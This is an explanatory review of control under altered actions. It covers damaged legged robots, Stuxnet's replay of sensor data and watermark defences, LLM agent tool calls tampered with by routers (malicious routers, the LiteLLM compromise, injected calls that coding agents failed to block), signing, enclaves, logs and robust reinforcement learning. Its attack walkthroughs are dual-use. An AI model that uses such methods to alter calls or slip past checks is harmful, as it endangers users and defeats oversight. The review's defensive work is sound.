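Another approach is to prepare a controller for each expected fault and switch between them using a set of monitors, each of which detects a specific failure. Alternatively, a single controller can keep adjusting its own settings as the system's response changes, without first identifying the fault. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) describes monitoring for specific failures and adaptive compensation as the two main directions of modern research. Switching is fast when the fault is one the designer expected, while adaptation takes time but can handle faults of unknown size.

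Compensation can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. If the speed sensor is faulty and the motor is fine, redistributing the force pushes a healthy vehicle off course. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) assumes that each machine has a detector that correctly locates the fault, though possibly late and with some error in estimating its severity, and that the damaged machine can still be stabilised. Stabilisation is not always possible. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023) explains that the complete loss of an actuator may require a repair or a spare part, because no change to the control law can replace the missing force.

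### Robots that keep moving with damage

Legged robots are a hard test of these methods because they can fall within a second of a fault. In most recent studies, researchers train a *policy*, a rule for choosing commands, through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. They usually train it in simulation, where they can disable joints without damaging a robot. Other researchers train policies to handle altered actions more generally, including ones that an adversary chooses.

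*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) multiplies each joint's command by a health value between 0 and 1, which is the standard formula without the bias. A neural network called HealthNet estimates the health of every joint from the last ten steps of commands and observations. The policy receives these estimates along with its usual observations. During training, HealthNet can learn from the true health values because the simulator sets them.

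They tested this on four simulated robots under 14,716 combinations of task and joint health. On flat ground, the two-legged robot Cassie scored 14.9 with a policy trained on a healthy body and 52.1 with the health-aware policy. A third policy, trained on the same damage but without health estimates, scored 16.9. For Cassie, training with damaged joints helped very little unless the policy was also given information about which joints were weak. Replacing the separate estimates with a single number for overall health reduced performance to 82% of the full method's.

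However, the ordinary policy did at least as well in about one in six of Cassie's conditions. The test included only faults with the same mathematical form as those in training, and each fault usually stayed constant through an episode. Zhang and colleagues leave locked joints, delays and real hardware to future work.

Gravina and colleagues trained a policy to keep Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, walking after a joint loses power. Heavy robots can't recover with quick, forceful steps as easily as small ones can, so the policy also controls the timing of its gait. During training, a network that evaluates the policy's actions receives data on which joint has failed, and the policy learns to infer equivalent information from recent sensor readings. Adding one past reading to the current one gave most of the benefit, probably because one time step is enough to show that a joint hasn't responded.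 In simulation, they cut power to a random joint on each of 1,024 robots walking over stepped terrain. Knee failures were the hardest to handle, and the robots often responded by walking on three legs. The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground after a knee lost power, but this was a demonstration, and they reported no success rate.

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated physical trials of a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with an arm on its back. One network estimates which leg joint has failed, and in one test it identified the right joint about 0.05 seconds after each fault. Another network adjusts the robot's posture. The arm's policy may command the body to lean forward and to the right to reach an object, but if the front-right leg has failed, that lean would topple the robot. The posture network then substitutes a safer lean, in effect overriding the arm policy's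 command from within the robot.

The task was to pick an object up from the ground and put it on a table. Zhong and colleagues ran 20 trials for each table height and type of fault:

| Table height | Weakened joint: stayed up / placed object | Joint without power: stayed up / placed object | Locked joint: stayed up / placed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
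| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

The last column tests locked joints, a fault the robot had never trained with. It failed to place the object more often than it fell, partly because the posture network did not produce the steep upward lean that the highest table required. Only the simulations included a rival controller for comparison. With one joint completely unpowered, the robot survived 80.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% without the fault estimator and 29.4% for a controller with no fault handling. All these tests involved a single faulty joint.

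Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one policy on a wide variety of randomly generated robot bodies and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds of its own movement. The policy adapts to a damaged robot as it would to any unfamiliar body, without a separate fault estimator. When they locked a knee on a real four-legged robot, the policy adapted to walk on the other three legs, although its training hadn't included this fault. If the robot fell, the policy kept the fall in memory and did better on later attempts.

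When a robot has lost whole legs, finding out what remains can take much longer. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), a search correctly identified the missing parts in 16 of 18 tests, but took about nine and a half minutes each time. Trying out new gaits is also difficult because each attempt moves the robot, and the next has to start where the last one ended. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) built this constraint into 108 simulated tasks with a six-legged robot whose legs were amputated, fractured or locked. The robot briefly tried out gaits, without returning to its starting position between trials, and then had to choose one that would keep working.

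### Stuxnet and false reports

All of these methods use sensor readings to work out what the actuators did, so false readings can do a great deal of damage. Glossop and colleagues disturbed either the actions or the observations of learned controllers balancing a simulated pole, and concluded that the controllers tolerated disturbed actions better. Recurring errors in the observations quickly made them fail. The comparison is rough because force and position error have no common scale, and because a brief unwanted force could bring the pole down while a brief error in the observations did little harm.

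An attacker can choose false readings that hide what the machine is doing. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To kill a centrifuge*, a detailed analysis by the security researcher Ralph Langner, distinguishes an attack on pressure from an attack on rotor speed. According to *More on Stuxnet* (2013), the pressure attack came years earlier and was about ten times as complex and stealthy.

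According to a summary on the news aggregator MacSurfer, Langner thinks the software in the earlier attack recorded 21 seconds of normal readings from the system that regulated the centrifuges. He thinks it then raised the pressure to put destructive stress on the rotors while playing the recording to the engineers in a loop. A technical account on the quotation site Quotables (2018) adds that the malicious code sat between the plant's equipment and its legitimate control program. That program kept running, but on false inputs, and the automatic alarms received the same false values as the people in the control room.

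Replaying old sensor readings can defeat the residual check on the wheel motor. An attacker records the speed sensor while the controller commands 8 volts, then plays the recording back while driving the wheel at 120 rpm. The model still predicts 80 rpm, and the recording averages 80 rpm with real sensor noise, so the residual looks normal. A second sensor doesn't help if the attacker replays its readings too, because both sensors then agree with each other and with the model. The attacker needs only a recording, not an understanding of the motor. Fault-tolerant control never starts because no fault is detected.

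This method is called a *replay attack*. It works best on machines that run steadily for long periods, such as centrifuges. If the controller reduced the command to 5 volts, the prediction would drop to 50 rpm while the replayed reading stayed at 80, and the alarm would go off at once. A looped recording also repeats its noise exactly, unlike a real sensor, although an attacker could hide this with a longer recording.

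Physical damage from an attack eventually shows, but people may blame it on wear. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that a major problem affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. It also cites officials who put the centrifuges' normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. At 10%, a plant would lose about two of every thousand centrifuges each week without sabotage, so an attacker who breaks a few more might go unnoticed for some time.

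### A secret signal in the command

Since changing the command exposes a replay, a controller can change it slightly all the time. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes this defence, called *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. A real machine responds to the signal, so the sensor readings contain a trace of it. A recording contains only the trace of an earlier signal, which doesn't match the current one.

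Suppose the controller adds or subtracts 0.2 volts at random before each reading, and the wheel responds immediately. The true speed then moves 2 rpm above or below 80, which is no larger than the sensor noise, so nobody could see the pattern by eye. To find it, the controller takes each reading's difference from 80, multiplies it by the 2 rpm rise or fall that it expected, and averages the products:

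$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i - 80),$$

where $w_i$ is the expected change, +2 or −2, and $y_i$ is the reading. With live readings, rises tend to match rises and falls tend to match falls, so $T$ averages 4. With a recording, matches and mismatches cancel and $T$ averages 0. After 10 readings, a cut-off of 2 would still wrongly reject live data about 6% of the time and accept a recording about 13% of the time. After 100 readings, or ten seconds, both errors are rare.

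The watermark makes the machine run less smoothly, even if no attack ever comes. In this example, the wheel's speed is never quite steady. A signal half as large would disturb it less, but the controller would need about four times as many readings to keep false alarms equally rare. Liu and colleagues look for the signal that gives the best detection for a given loss of control performance, and they give a procedure for approaching it when the machine's exact properties are unknown. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes a scheme that reduces this loss by adding the watermark only periodically, though a replay can then go undetected while the watermark is off.

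Some control systems can detect a replay without a watermark. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) cites an algebraic condition for whether a system can do this, and earlier researchers proposed watermarks for systems that can't detect replays efficiently. Timestamps on the data are another option, but an attacker who can rewrite the readings may also be able to rewrite the timestamps, unless something like a cryptographic signature protects them.

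If the watermark is missing from the sensor readings, the readings don't reflect the current commands, but the cause could be either a fault or tampering. A sensor frozen at 80 rpm would fail to show the watermark, and so would a motor that had stopped responding to small changes in voltage.

The defence also depends on keeping the signal secret. An attacker who can read the outgoing commands and has a good model of the motor can calculate how a healthy wheel would respond to each one, watermark included, and send back those readings with some noise added. Code placed where Stuxnet was, between the control program and the equipment, could in principle see every command. To catch such an attacker, the plant would need a measurement that doesn't pass through the compromised controller, such as a separate speed sensor wired to its own display.

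## Tool calls altered between the model and the tool

A tool call is text and can reach the tool exactly as the model wrote it, so any difference means that something changed it. With a motor, by contrast, engineers have to choose how large a difference counts as a fault, because motors rarely deliver exactly the torque commanded. But several programs handle a tool call on its way to the tool, and some change it for good reasons, so a difference isn't always a fault. The tool also usually has no copy of the original to compare with what it received.

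### The path of a call

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, trace the route that a call takes. For an agent that cancels a car rental, the steps are:

1. The model writes the name of the cancellation tool and its arguments, such as the reservation number. The arguments are usually in JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field with a value.
2. The provider, which runs the model on its servers, turns this text into a structured tool call.
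3. A router, if there is one, forwards the call. Routers give developers a single address for many providers' models, so they often translate between the providers' formats.
4. The client library, which handles the agent's communication with the provider, converts the call into values that the agent's code can use.
5. The agent framework, which is part of the harness, looks up the tool and often checks that the arguments have the right names and types.
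6. A permission check allows or refuses the call and logs the decision. The check may be a program or a person.
7. The tool reads the arguments again and carries out the operation, often by inserting them into a command, a file path or a database query.

A permission check and a tool may interpret the same call by different rules, so a system should interpret each call once and pass that interpretation to the tool.

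### Helpful changes that alter the meaning

Providers usually send a response in pieces as the model generates it, and the connection can break partway through. Some software repairs the incomplete text, which helps applications display an answer as it arrives. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off a tool call in the middle of the number 12. The repair code in LangChain, a popular agent framework, closed the unfinished text and returned 1, while stricter software rejected the fragment. If the number were the length of a car rental extension in days, the customer would get one day instead of twelve, and the call would look normal.

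Converting a value from one type to another can also change it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that one official toolkit for connecting agents to tools turns the text "12" into the number 12, while another rejects it. This conversion is harmless for a quantity, but a reservation code of "0012" would lose its leading zeros. Very long numbers can change too, because many programs store numbers in a format that represents every whole number exactly only up to $2^{53}$, or about 9 quadrillion. In that format, 9,007,199,254,740,993 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992, which could be someone else's reservation.

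Companies also use middleware to keep secrets from the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system called Portcullis that masks sensitive fields in a prompt and restores them in the reply. The model might write a call that sends a receipt to "CUSTOMER_1", which the middleware would replace with the real email address. If it restored the wrong address, the receipt would go to a stranger. The masking is an override because the company has the authority to require it, but restoring the wrong address would be a fault.

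*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists two other normal things that routers do. A router may store responses and reuse them for repeated requests to save money. But a stored tool call reflects the situation when the model made it, and the booking may have changed since then. A router may also switch to a backup model that the user has accepted. The call can then reach the tool unaltered even though a different model made the decision.

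### Why a router can read everything

Programs normally encrypt web traffic with TLS, a protocol that protects a connection between two endpoints. An agent that uses a router has two such connections, one from the agent to the router and another from the router to the provider. As Xie and colleagues explain, the router ends the first connection and opens the second, so it has the whole exchange in readable form, including the user's messages, the model's tool calls, the tools' outputs and any passwords they contain. The router doesn't have to break the encryption because it is a legitimate endpoint of both connections.

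The router needs some of this access to do its job. It checks the customer's key, reads the name of the requested model, attaches its own credentials for the model's provider and counts usage for billing. If the agent encrypted the entire message for the provider, the router couldn't read the model's name, which it needs to route the request. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that users who allow a router to read their traffic never agreed to let it rewrite the actions their agents execute. In the usual setup, though, a router that can read the traffic can also rewrite it.

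A router is easy to put in this position. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large routing service. Of the 25 that were interactive agents or similar programs, 23 let users supply their own key or a custom address. These figures measure how many applications support routers, not how many people use an untrustworthy one. Users may also not know how many routers handle their traffic. They choose only the first, which may pass requests on to others, as Crosley notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

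### How often routers misbehave

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine routers (about 2%), one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed.

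Two routers misbehaved only under certain conditions, so the tests may have missed others that would alter later requests. However, the sample came largely from free services and informal marketplaces, so the 2% rate may not apply to routers run by established companies.

Liu and colleagues also examined how an honest router can expose its users by setting up poorly secured decoys and recording what other people sent through them. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens (the word fragments that models process) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so no one would have reviewed an altered command before it ran.

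In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and found no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses to ordinary requests for code and setup instructions. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 9 in every 428 routers insert malicious code, a random sample of 20 would include no malicious routers about 65% of the time. They also chose services with English websites and ordinary payment methods, and sent standalone requests that might not trigger an attack aimed at working agents.

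Another discrepancy was that four routers returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly turned tools off, although none did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later. The cause is unclear. A router might have lost the setting while converting formats, or ignored it. In either case, the agent's own software can enforce the setting by discarding any call that arrives when tools are off.

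For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The routers may have added text to the requests or counted tokens differently. Added text could change the model's output, and the tool call would still match that output exactly.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A trustworthy router can become dangerous if someone tampers with its software. This happened to LiteLLM, an open-source router that developers can run themselves. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its own code. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed an access token, and malicious releases then appeared on PyPI, the public index where programmers download Python packages.

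The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, and a second followed soon after. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, report that PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in that time. The number of victims may be smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The same analysis found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not have version restrictions that excluded the malicious releases. LiteLLM's official server image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its packages.

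During installation, the malware collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. Datadog Security Labs advised treating every credential on an affected machine as exposed. PyPI describes this as theft and reports no rewritten tool calls. But LiteLLM sits between agents and models, so attackers who controlled its code could also have altered calls. Crosley also describes a later flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send out its provider keys.

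### What coding agents do with an inserted call

Fu and colleagues tested whether an agent would act on a malicious call, which the router measurements did not establish. They used SIDEL, a system that places a router that the researchers control between a coding agent and its model. They recorded an agent working normally on a real software bug, then replayed the model's responses and inserted one malicious call at a random point. They replayed recorded responses so that any difference came from the insertion rather than from chance variation in the model.

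The experiment tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 handwritten malicious calls, 100 each for running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. The calls were inserted with four levels of subtlety, and each was tried on three bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per setup.

None of the agents blocked any inserted calls, even with stricter built-in settings. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, which has no effect on a call that the router adds later. Some agents can have a model review risky calls, but the review requests also pass through the router. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person repeatedly approves actions, so the study doesn't show how often a person would catch these calls.

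The insertions often did little visible harm to the agent's work. With Claude Code running on four models, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who only checks whether the bug is fixed might notice nothing.

Fu and colleagues then added two safeguards to Claude Code: an allowlist that permits only approved web domains and software packages, and a review by a separate model, which they reached directly rather than through the router. The table gives the range of results across the four levels of subtlety.

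| Safeguard | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

The allowlist can't stop a harmful command that contains no domain or package name. The system also never sent the reviewers edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls. Kimi blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones at some levels, which could lead developers to turn the review off. Stronger reviewers and broader coverage might improve these numbers.

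Other checks on content have similar limits. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues' anomaly screening flagged 89% of plain insertions but only about half of the evasive ones. When Luo and colleagues tested detectors on altered code, the best content detector caught 30% of the changes. A malicious edit can look like ordinary code, so it helps to check where a call came from as well as what it contains.

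### Signed responses

A digital signature can show that a call came from the provider. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. The obvious approach is to sign the whole response, but a router that harmlessly rearranges its fields would then invalidate the signature. Luo and colleagues propose a scheme called sign-c that signs only the parts that determine what the agent does:

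1. A gateway at the provider's end extracts the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, and writes them in a standard form.
2. It computes a hash of this text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. It also computes a hash of the agent's request.
3. It signs both hashes together with the session and turn numbers.
4. The router forwards the response and the signature.
5. A small program beside the agent puts the received calls into the same standard form and recomputes the hashes. If they don't match the signature, it discards the response before the agent acts.

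Written as a formula, the signed record is

$$b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q)),\ H(\kappa(c)) \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the session, $t$ the turn, $q$ the request and $c$ the tool calls. The function $\kappa$ puts text into the standard form, and $H$ computes the hash.

Suppose the model outputs a call to cancel a car rental. If the router only changes the order of the fields, the standard form stays the same and the signature check passes. If it changes one digit of the reservation number, the second hash changes and the check fails. If it resends a genuine cancellation from an earlier turn, the turn number is wrong. Checking the turn number stops the kind of replay that hid Stuxnet's sabotage, at least for messages between the model and the agent.

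The router could also remove the signature and make it look as if the provider doesn't sign its responses. The program beside the agent must therefore already have the provider's public key and a rule that every response from this provider must be signed. It must get both through a channel that the router doesn't control. The router can still withhold a response, but the agent will then detect the failure.

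Luo and colleagues put the scheme on a popular open-source router. The scheme rejected every altered response in their tests and accepted all 694 unaltered responses in a benchmark of agent tasks. It added about 3 milliseconds to model responses that typically took 18 seconds. The only harmless changes they tested were reordered fields and altered spacing. They did not test translation between providers' formats or the reassembly of responses sent in pieces, where signature checks might reject more legitimate traffic.

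A valid signature shows that the tool calls match the ones that left the provider's gateway in response to this request. It doesn't protect the model's explanation to the user, which a router could still rewrite. It also doesn't cover changes made after the check, such as those Yang and colleagues found harnesses making to commands on Windows.

The check also rejects authorised changes. If a company's router replaces a risky call with a safer one, the signature check fails just as it would for an attacker's change. The company could put its safety gate on the agent's side, after the signature check. Wu and colleagues also mention the option of keeping verifiable records of changes made along the way.

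The main obstacle is getting providers to sign their responses. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did so. Developers who don't need a router can avoid the problem by connecting directly to the provider, but they lose the convenience of using many models through one service.

### Attested relays

Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that doesn't need the provider's cooperation. It handles readable messages inside an *enclave*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the person who runs the machine. The hardware also provides *attestation*, a signed statement containing a hash of the enclave's code, so that a distant user can check what code is running inside.

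The process works as follows:

1. The router's operator publishes the source code for the enclave and records a signed description of it in a public log.
2. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reviews the code, builds it and saves the resulting hash.
3. At the start of each session, a program on the user's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that contains the hash of its code, the random number and a fingerprint of the current connection.
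4. The user's program sends the request only if the hash matches the saved one and the other two values are correct. The random number prevents someone from reusing an old attestation, and the fingerprint prevents someone from borrowing an attestation from another connection.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the response unchanged. The rest of the router runs outside the enclave, where it chooses an account and receives usage counts for billing, but not the messages.

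The user's trust depends on someone reading the code inside the enclave, which is only 851 lines long. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source system. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, though a determined attacker might hide a flaw more carefully.

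The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, which is little compared with a model response of about a second. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave added about 2 milliseconds. The delay was longer for larger requests, at 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes.

AEGIS also helps with the interrupted response that turned 12 into 1. The enclave forwards the end-of-response marker only if the provider finished sending the response, so the user's software can recognise and reject an incomplete call. The enclave doesn't repair arguments, redact secrets or translate formats, because users could then no longer assume that messages arrive unchanged.

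Attestation proves which code is running but doesn't prove that the code is harmless. If the reviewer misses a flaw, the enclave will run the flawed code and the attestation will still be valid. The guarantee also depends on the hardware, and researchers have broken the protections of some enclaves. Even when the code and hardware are sound, the operator can observe the size and timing of the encrypted messages, which Xie and colleagues warn can be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

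### Tamper-evident logs

Signatures and attested relays try to prevent an agent from acting on an altered call. A tamper-evident log instead helps people find out later what happened. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a different system with the same name, which checks an agent's calls before they run and records each decision. It signs every record and links it to the one before:

$$h_n = H(d_n \,\|\, h_{n-1}).$$

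Here $d_n$ is the content of record $n$, $h_n$ is its hash, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. If someone later changes the reservation number in record 5, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the old hash included in record 6, so an auditor can locate the change.

Someone could delete the last few records in the chain and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent. Someone with the signing key could also rewrite a record and rebuild everything after it. Keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere else makes both changes detectable. The public log that Xie and colleagues use for their source code works on a similar principle, with outside observers checking that it shows everyone the same history.

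An intact log proves that nobody has changed the records since they were written, but not that they were accurate. Its value as evidence also depends on where the calls are logged. If the agent's machine logs incoming calls, the log records whatever a malicious router sent. If calls are logged at the permission check, the log contains the calls that were approved, but a later fault could still have changed what ran. To find where a call changed, an investigator needs records from at least two points on its path, such as the provider and the tool.

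### Correctly delivered bad decisions

All of these methods can work perfectly while the agent does the wrong thing. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet cancelled an airline booking that was too old to qualify, a signature would have confirmed that the cancellation came from the model, an attested relay would have delivered it unchanged, and a log would have preserved it. The same is true of calls that result from prompt injection. Xie and colleagues explicitly say that their design isn't meant to protect against harmful calls that the model itself produces.

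A permission check can stop some of these calls because it examines what they would do. The check by Yuan and colleagues treats the model as untrusted. It looks for 22 suspicious patterns, blocks calls that break its rules and holds other risky calls until a person approves them. It blocked all 48 attacks in their test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But the attacks were of known types, and because the check runs in the client library, it can't stop an action that bypasses that library.

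Pattern matching also wouldn't catch the mistaken airline cancellation, because nothing about the call looked dangerous. A permission check would need to look up when the customer made the booking and apply the airline's rules to refuse it. The booking server could still crash after accepting a correct and approved call, so the agent may need to check whether the cancellation took effect.

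## How agents plan and learn when their actions are altered

Most research on how agents can choose well when their actions may be altered uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for most of the damaged walking robots. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action according to its policy, receives a numerical reward, and ends up in a new state. The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is called a *Markov decision process*.

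This standard model assumes that an agent executes the action it chooses. When that assumption fails, the agent can plan for alterations it has been warned about, or learn from experience as alterations occur.

### Planning for a replaced or disturbed action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, imagine an adversary with limited control over what the agent does. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the limit. In their first criterion, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$ at every step, so the executed action follows

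$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's. The second criterion is for actions that are quantities, such as torques. Here the adversary changes every action a little, and the executed action is

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

Under both criteria, the agent looks for the policy that gets the most reward against the most harmful adversary. The first criterion covers cases like a robot that someone occasionally shoves, and the second covers cases like a robot that is heavier than its designers expected.

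Suppose a robot can take a short route along a ledge or a longer, safe route. The short route is worth 10, but at one step a wrong move sends the robot over the edge, for a total of −100. The safe route is worth 6 whatever happens. Under the first criterion, the short route is worth

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 10 + \alpha\cdot(-100) = 10 - 110\alpha.$$

This equals 6 when $\alpha = 4/110$, or about 3.6%. The robot should take the ledge if $\alpha$ is lower and the safe route if it is higher. If the ledge had five such steps, the robot would have to execute all five as intended, and this threshold would fall to 0.7%.

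These thresholds assume that every replacement is the worst one possible. Suppose instead that a fault picks one of four directions at random, and only one leads over the edge while the others do no harm. With one dangerous step, the short route is then worth $10 - 27.5\alpha$ and stops being the better choice at $\alpha = 14.5\%$. A robot that plans for an adversary gives up the short route at a quarter of that value. This caution may be sensible if the danger is tampering, but not if an override would pull the robot back from the edge.

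Under the second criterion, the agent may also need to be unpredictable. For example, suppose a robot in a doorway earns a reward equal to the distance it moves, left or right. It can choose any move of up to one metre, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the executed move is the average of its choice and the adversary's. If it always chooses a metre to the left, the adversary can choose a metre to the right, and the robot stays where it is. The adversary can cancel any other fixed choice too. If the robot instead tosses a coin between a metre left and a metre right, it moves half a metre on average, whatever the adversary does. Under the first criterion, the two actions never combine, so randomising gains nothing, and Tessler and colleagues prove that some fixed policy is always optimal.

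### Training controllers to withstand alterations

Tessler and colleagues tested both criteria on simulated robots. They trained one neural network to control the robot and another to act as the adversary, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. They then tested the controllers without the adversary, replacing some of the robot's actions with random ones or changing the robot's mass. In most tasks, both criteria produced better controllers than DDPG, the ordinary method they started from. The controllers were often better even when nothing was altered, perhaps because the adversary kept them from fitting the training conditions too closely.

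Pole balancing was an exception, with the first criterion doing worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for the task or that settings chosen on a hopping robot did not suit it. They had no guarantee that the networks would find the best robust policy, because their proof covers the first criterion with exact calculations, which neural networks only approximate.

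Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, supply stronger guarantees for problems small enough to write out as a table. In their version of the first criterion, the best achievable value of a state at step $h$ is

$$V_h(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q_h(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q_h(s,b),$$

where $Q_h(s,a)$ is the value of executing action $a$ at that step and doing as well as possible afterwards. The formula weights the agent's best action against the adversary's worst. An agent that knows the problem can start from the last step and work backwards. At the dangerous step on the ledge, the two values are 10 and −100, which gives $10 - 110\alpha$ again.

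Their algorithm also works when the agent doesn't know the rewards or the effects of its actions in advance. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each value, and the gap between them limits how far the current policy can be from the best one. For a small permitted error $\varepsilon$, the number of practice episodes it needs grows in proportion to

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

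apart from logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general even when nothing alters the actions, so robustness adds little to the amount of practice required. However, the agent has to know $\alpha$ and practise in a simulator that plays the adversary. The result is also little use for a walking robot, whose joints can be in far too many positions to list.

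For robots of that kind, Nie, Fu and colleagues let an adversary add a disturbance of limited size to every action (*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, 2025). They train one network to estimate the robot's reward under the worst permitted disturbances and another to estimate its reward without disturbances, with no separate network to play the adversary. Training improves a weighted combination of the two estimates, so ordinary performance counts as well as robustness.

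They compared this method with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and with the better of the two 2019 methods on each test. The table gives average scores without an attack and under the strongest attack:

| Simulated robot | TD3: no attack / attack | 2019 methods: no attack / attack | Nie and colleagues: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
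| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The 2019 methods did much worse here than in their original tests, and on two robots they performed worse than ordinary training even under attack. This may be partly because TD3 is a stronger starting point than DDPG. Nie and colleagues also tuned their own method for each task. Even with this tuning, the strongest attack reduced their HalfCheetah controller's score by 73%.

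A robust policy still sends its commands through the channel that alters them. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) try to repair drone commands that an attacker overwrites in memory. They put a small neural network between the controller and the motors. The network trains on examples in which the attack is known, but in flight it must infer the right command from the drone's recent movements and past actions. When the attacker corrupted one of the four command values, the drone completed 95% of its missions, compared with 40% for an ordinary learned controller and 50% for one designed to resist false sensor readings. With all four values corrupted, it completed 67% and the other two completed none. The design gives an attacker less time to interfere, but the repaired command could still be altered on its way to the motors.

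### The chosen policy and the executed policy

A robust planner is told what kind of alteration to expect. A learner may have no such warning, and whether it adapts depends on how it updates its estimates. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one component to the standard model, an *action selection function*

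$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The agent's own policy is the chosen policy, which they call "virtual". The executed policy, which they call "empirical", is

$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s).$$

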